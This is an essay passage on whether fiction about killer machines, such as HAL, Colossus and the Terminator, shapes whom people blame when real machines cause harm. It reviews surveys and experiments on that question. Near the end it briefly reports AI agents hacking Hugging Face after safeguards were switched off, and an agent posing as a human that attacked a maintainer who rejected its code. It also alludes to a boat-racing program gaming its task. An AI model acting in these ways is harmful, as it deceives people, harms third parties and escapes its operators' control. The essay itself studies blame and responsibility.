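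Kneer and Christen suggest two reasons why people might hold machines responsible. People may overestimate what the machines can do, or they may take the intentional stance out of habit and blame the machine without really believing that it has intentions. Neither explanation gives us much reason to trust the verdict, since in the first case the blame depends on a factual error, and in the second people don't believe in the mind that would justify it. Some people may instead knowingly use a thinner notion of blame, like the one Altehenger and colleagues apply to the ruthless taxi. If so, they aren't mistaken, but they also aren't saying that the machine deserves to suffer for what it did.

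Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that the urge to punish someone can't justify punishment when a robot does harm and nobody is a clear candidate for blame. He compares the urge to an implicit bias, which people should take responsibility for rather than simply act on. Véliz's worry that blaming machines lets guilty people off is another reason to resist it. Kneer and Christen cite a study in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person. They share Danaher's worry that manufacturers could exploit this on purpose. For example, a hospital might replace its dispensing card with a talking robot that apologises for its mistakes. If patients then blamed the robot more and the hospital less, they would be wrong about both, because the robot would still be following the same eight rows as the card.

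## Whether fiction shapes judgements about machines

Dennett kept a newspaper cutting, dated 9 December 1981, about a death at a Kawasaki factory in Akashi, Japan. A repairman had entered the workspace of a robotic arm without following the instructions for shutting it down. The arm malfunctioned and pushed him against a machine for milling gearwheels, which crushed him. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran the story under the headline "Robot killed repairman, Japan reports".

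Dennett asks why a Philadelphia newspaper reported an industrial accident involving a robot in Japan, when machines kill workers somewhere every day. He answers that people imagine a robot might have a mind and evil intentions, and so might be capable of murder. A factory arm of that time did little more than repeat stored movements, so it was much more like the dispensing card than like HAL. If Dennett is right, the obvious source of readers' idea of a murderous robot is fiction rather than factories.

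One press cutting is weak evidence, though. Robots were still fairly new in 1981, and editors like new kinds of accident. The first deaths involving self-driving cars also made international news, although probably few people thought the cars wanted to kill anyone.

The idea that fiction shapes how people judge machines combines three claims: that people know machines like HAL from fiction, that this changes what they believe about real machines, and that it changes whom they blame when a real machine does harm. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

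### Who knows about killer machines

Most people have seen a film about AI. According to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19% of people in a 2016 CBS News survey had seen none of several such films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In a Blumberg survey, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, though that figure doesn't show how much came from films.

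*Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes an interview study in which most participants responded to the term "AI" by describing science fiction films they had watched. Their examples included HAL, Skynet from *The Terminator* and Ultron from the *Avengers* films.

Fiction was much less prominent in *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), a survey of 1,078 people in the UK. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots, but only 14 respondents mentioned fiction. Six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, two named *The Terminator*, and nobody named *2001* or *Colossus*.

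In the survey, 44% of respondents had heard the basic idea behind such stories, that computers might become more powerful than people. When asked about this, 45% were concerned and 7% excited, while 30% thought it likely and 16% unlikely. These figures can't show that the idea came from films, because the question was whether people had heard it "in the media or in conversation". Cave and colleagues were surprised that people with less education and lower incomes were less likely than others to have heard it (39% against 47%), given that British tabloids often illustrate harmless stories about AI with pictures of the Terminator.

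### Whether films change beliefs

*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) reports a survey of 379 older adults, whose average age was 66. People who recalled more robots from the media were less anxious about robots. Those who recalled human-like robots, or robots they had felt sorry for, also had more positive attitudes. This is the opposite of what we might expect if murderous machines in films made people afraid of real ones.

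The survey asked people to recall up to three robot films. According to Penn State, 160 people recalled one, 129 recalled two and 90 recalled three, so everyone recalled at least one. The results can therefore be used to compare people who recalled one film with people who recalled two or three, but not with people who recalled none. The university's announcement also quotes the claim that sympathetic and human-like film robots "reduce anxiety". A survey can't establish this, because people who already like robots may watch more films about them and remember them better.

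*Optimus Primed* (Banks, 2020) repeated part of this survey with 410 people in the United States. Participants explained what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works, then named as many robot characters as they could, and then watched a video of a real robot. The characters they remembered had little to do with their ideas of what real robots are. Banks suggests that sympathy for fictional robots may carry over into how people judge a real one, but the evidence for this is also correlational.

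*My Boss the Computer* (2021) includes *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in a list of dystopian works and claims that such fiction has greatly influenced how the public sees AI. It doesn't test this claim, and it acknowledges contrary evidence. In a study of nearly 500 people from several countries, those from the United States, where Hollywood makes so many of these films, were the most positive about robots.

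Views about weapons may be different. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. They report in Good Authority that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the survey of older adults, because someone can be comfortable with a robot that carries the shopping and still object to one that chooses whom to shoot.

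Young and Carpenter also tested two ways campaigners might influence opinion. They tried calling the weapons "killer robots", and they asked half of the sample about the films first, to bring the films to mind. Neither made a significant difference overall, but the keenest science fiction viewers opposed the weapons more strongly if they answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter's summary doesn't give the size of this effect, and a result found in only one subgroup needs repeating before anyone relies on it. They conclude that most Americans who oppose the weapons are worried about the weapons themselves. Carpenter similarly argues elsewhere that campaigners channel public concern about autonomous weapons rather than manufacture it.

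Markus Appel and colleagues showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards. This is better evidence of an effect than any of the surveys, because the researchers decided who watched which film. But a clear idea can still be wrong. For example, a viewer might come away from *2001* with a very clear idea of AI and expect a chatbot to be afraid of being switched off.

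### Whether fiction changes blame

None of these studies asked viewers whom they would blame if a real machine killed someone. There is some evidence that fiction can change moral judgements about people. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments found no sign that the stories reduced trust in politics, though many had assumed they would. Judging whether radical political action is justified is quite different from judging whether a machine is to blame.

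Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested language that makes a machine sound like a character in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 718 people in the United States articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version of the language-model article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, such as a customer's wasted trip after a restaurant's chatbot gave the wrong opening hours.

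The human-like wording made little or no difference to the rankings. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, so they could treat the result as evidence that the wording hardly matters. An ordinary significance test could only have failed to find an effect. But for language models alone, the evidence about the AI's own share of responsibility was inconclusive. They also point out that years of exposure might have an effect that one sitting doesn't.

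Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as probable if the first view had changed as if it had not, and about 37 times as probable for the second. But the evidence suggested little or no change in how responsible they held users and developers, and the result for the AI system was inconclusive. So people can become much more worried about AI without changing their minds about which people should answer for it. These articles were factual, and a film might have a different effect.

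*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes an experiment in which wording had some effect on judgements of responsibility. All 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version said that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure, while the other avoided making Dr. A.I. the subject of the sentence. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

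| Average rating | Dr. A.I. as agent | Dr. A.I. as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages barely differ. In a statistical model that accounted for students' experience with AI, those with little experience held Dr. A.I. more responsible when it was the agent (p = 0.032). In the same model, the company got less responsibility in that version, but this is hard to accept without more evidence because its average rating was slightly higher there. Apart from their grammar, the two versions also differed in that one referred to what Dr. A.I. "knew" about its users and the other to the company's data. As in the story about Jarvis and the potato field, the students may have been reacting to a claim about knowledge.

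### HAL and Colossus in particular

No study discussed here isolates the effect of HAL or Colossus, so it is conjecture that either has changed whom people blame for what real machines do, even if it seems plausible.

It is also unclear how much the Terminator films shape fears of autonomous weapons. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, who has written a book on these weapons. Scharre is struck by how often the films come up in debates about the weapons, and wonders whether people would fear them without the films. Carpenter points out in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that scholars often claim that popular culture affects global policy but rarely test this empirically. For her own study, she interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. These methods are good for learning how campaigners use films, but they can't show what would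 have happened without the films.

Testing whether HAL affects how people judge machines would not be difficult. Researchers could show some participants all of *2001* and others a version that stops before HAL kills anyone. A week later, both groups would read about the dispensing table and say whom they blamed for the overdose. *Colossus* might work better than *2001*, since fewer participants are likely to know the story already.

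### How a story might affect judgement

Fiction may shape judgements about machines because vivid examples come to mind easily. Banks describes someone who has seen many silver, humanoid robots behave violently on screen. A real robot that looks like them may remind this person of violence, even though it has done nothing threatening. Young and Carpenter's experiment partly tests this idea, because asking people about films should make the films easier to recall. The questions had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, although they may have affected the keenest viewers.

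Another suggestion is that a voice and a face lead people to attribute a mind to a machine. HAL has no face, but its calm voice makes it easy to think of as a person. According to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, a study of driving assistants found that people's judgements didn't depend on whether the assistant warned the driver in words or by vibrating the steering wheel. Both assistants gave the same simple warning, so a long conversation might still have an effect. Malle's group found that people put more blame on machines that looked less human, which doesn't fit the suggestion very well either.

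Stories also tend to need a character who wants something. HAL and Colossus have aims that bring them into conflict with people, whereas a card with a copying error is hard to build a plot around. Films may therefore show far more machines that harm people deliberately than machines that malfunction, and viewers may come to expect a motive behind real accidents. This seems plausible, but none of the experiments above tests it. The film of *2001* leaves HAL's motives unclear while Clarke's novel explains them, so researchers could compare how people who know only the film and people who know only the novel judge a real machine.

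### "Rogue" machines in the news

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, Engadget's headline called the attack a "rogue hacking incident" and IBTimes UK's referred to "Rogue AI Agents". The word "rogue" suggests that the agents had broken away from the people in charge of them. This is partly right, but it leaves out OpenAI's own part in what happened, such as switching off some of its safeguards.

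The word "rogue" doesn't show that the headline writers had HAL in mind, since people also speak of rogue states and rogue elephants. Calling a trader who loses a bank's money "rogue" doesn't stop anyone from asking why his managers failed to notice. Similarly, both headlines named OpenAI as the defendant. Lotz's headline about the September lawsuit didn't mention agents, only that OpenAI faced a lawsuit after a hack.

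If Hou and colleagues are right, a single headline of either kind will hardly change whom readers hold responsible. The Dr. A.I. experiment gives slightly more reason to worry about readers who know little about AI. Neither study tested the word "rogue", which, unlike "think" or "decide", implies that the machine has done something wrong.

### Scapegoats and warnings

The philosopher Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that the more people humanise AI, the easier it becomes for its creators to avoid responsibility. Research by Joo partly supports this. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people blamed an AI system more if they saw it as human-like. They tended to give the company less of the blame when they had to divide it, but blamed the company just as much when they rated each party separately.

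The danger therefore seems greatest where someone has to divide up a fixed amount, as a jury does with damages, whereas a newspaper reader can be angry with both the machine and the company. Joo's research is also about seeing AI as human-like, whatever the reason, so it doesn't show that films are responsible.

Sometimes people can direct a complaint only at the machine, for reasons that have nothing to do with fiction. In the OpenClaw incident that Nguyen and colleagues examined, an agent operating under an invented human identity offered a change to the code of an open-source project. When the volunteer who maintained the project rejected the change, the agent attacked them. Because the agent's operator was unknown, the volunteer could hardly have directed a complaint at anyone else, even if they had never seen a film about AI.

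Ed Finn worried in the *New York Times* that stories about killer robots are a dangerous way to think about AI because they influence decisions about how it should operate. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* is more hopeful, as its title suggests, and uses the Terminator as its example. Khan's comparison of HAL with the boat-racing program shows how fiction might help. Someone who remembers HAL or Colossus already has some idea of how a machine could hurt people who get in the way of its task.

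Both sides could be right, because a story can accurately depict a danger while misleading people about who is to blame for it. HAL is a good example of a machine that can't reconcile its instructions with people's safety, but it is a poor guide to the motives of the agents at OpenAI, which showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone, and to the dispensing card, which has no motives. If the man's widow had learned about machines mostly from *2001*, she might ask why the card wanted to harm her husband before she asked who had copied out the doses.
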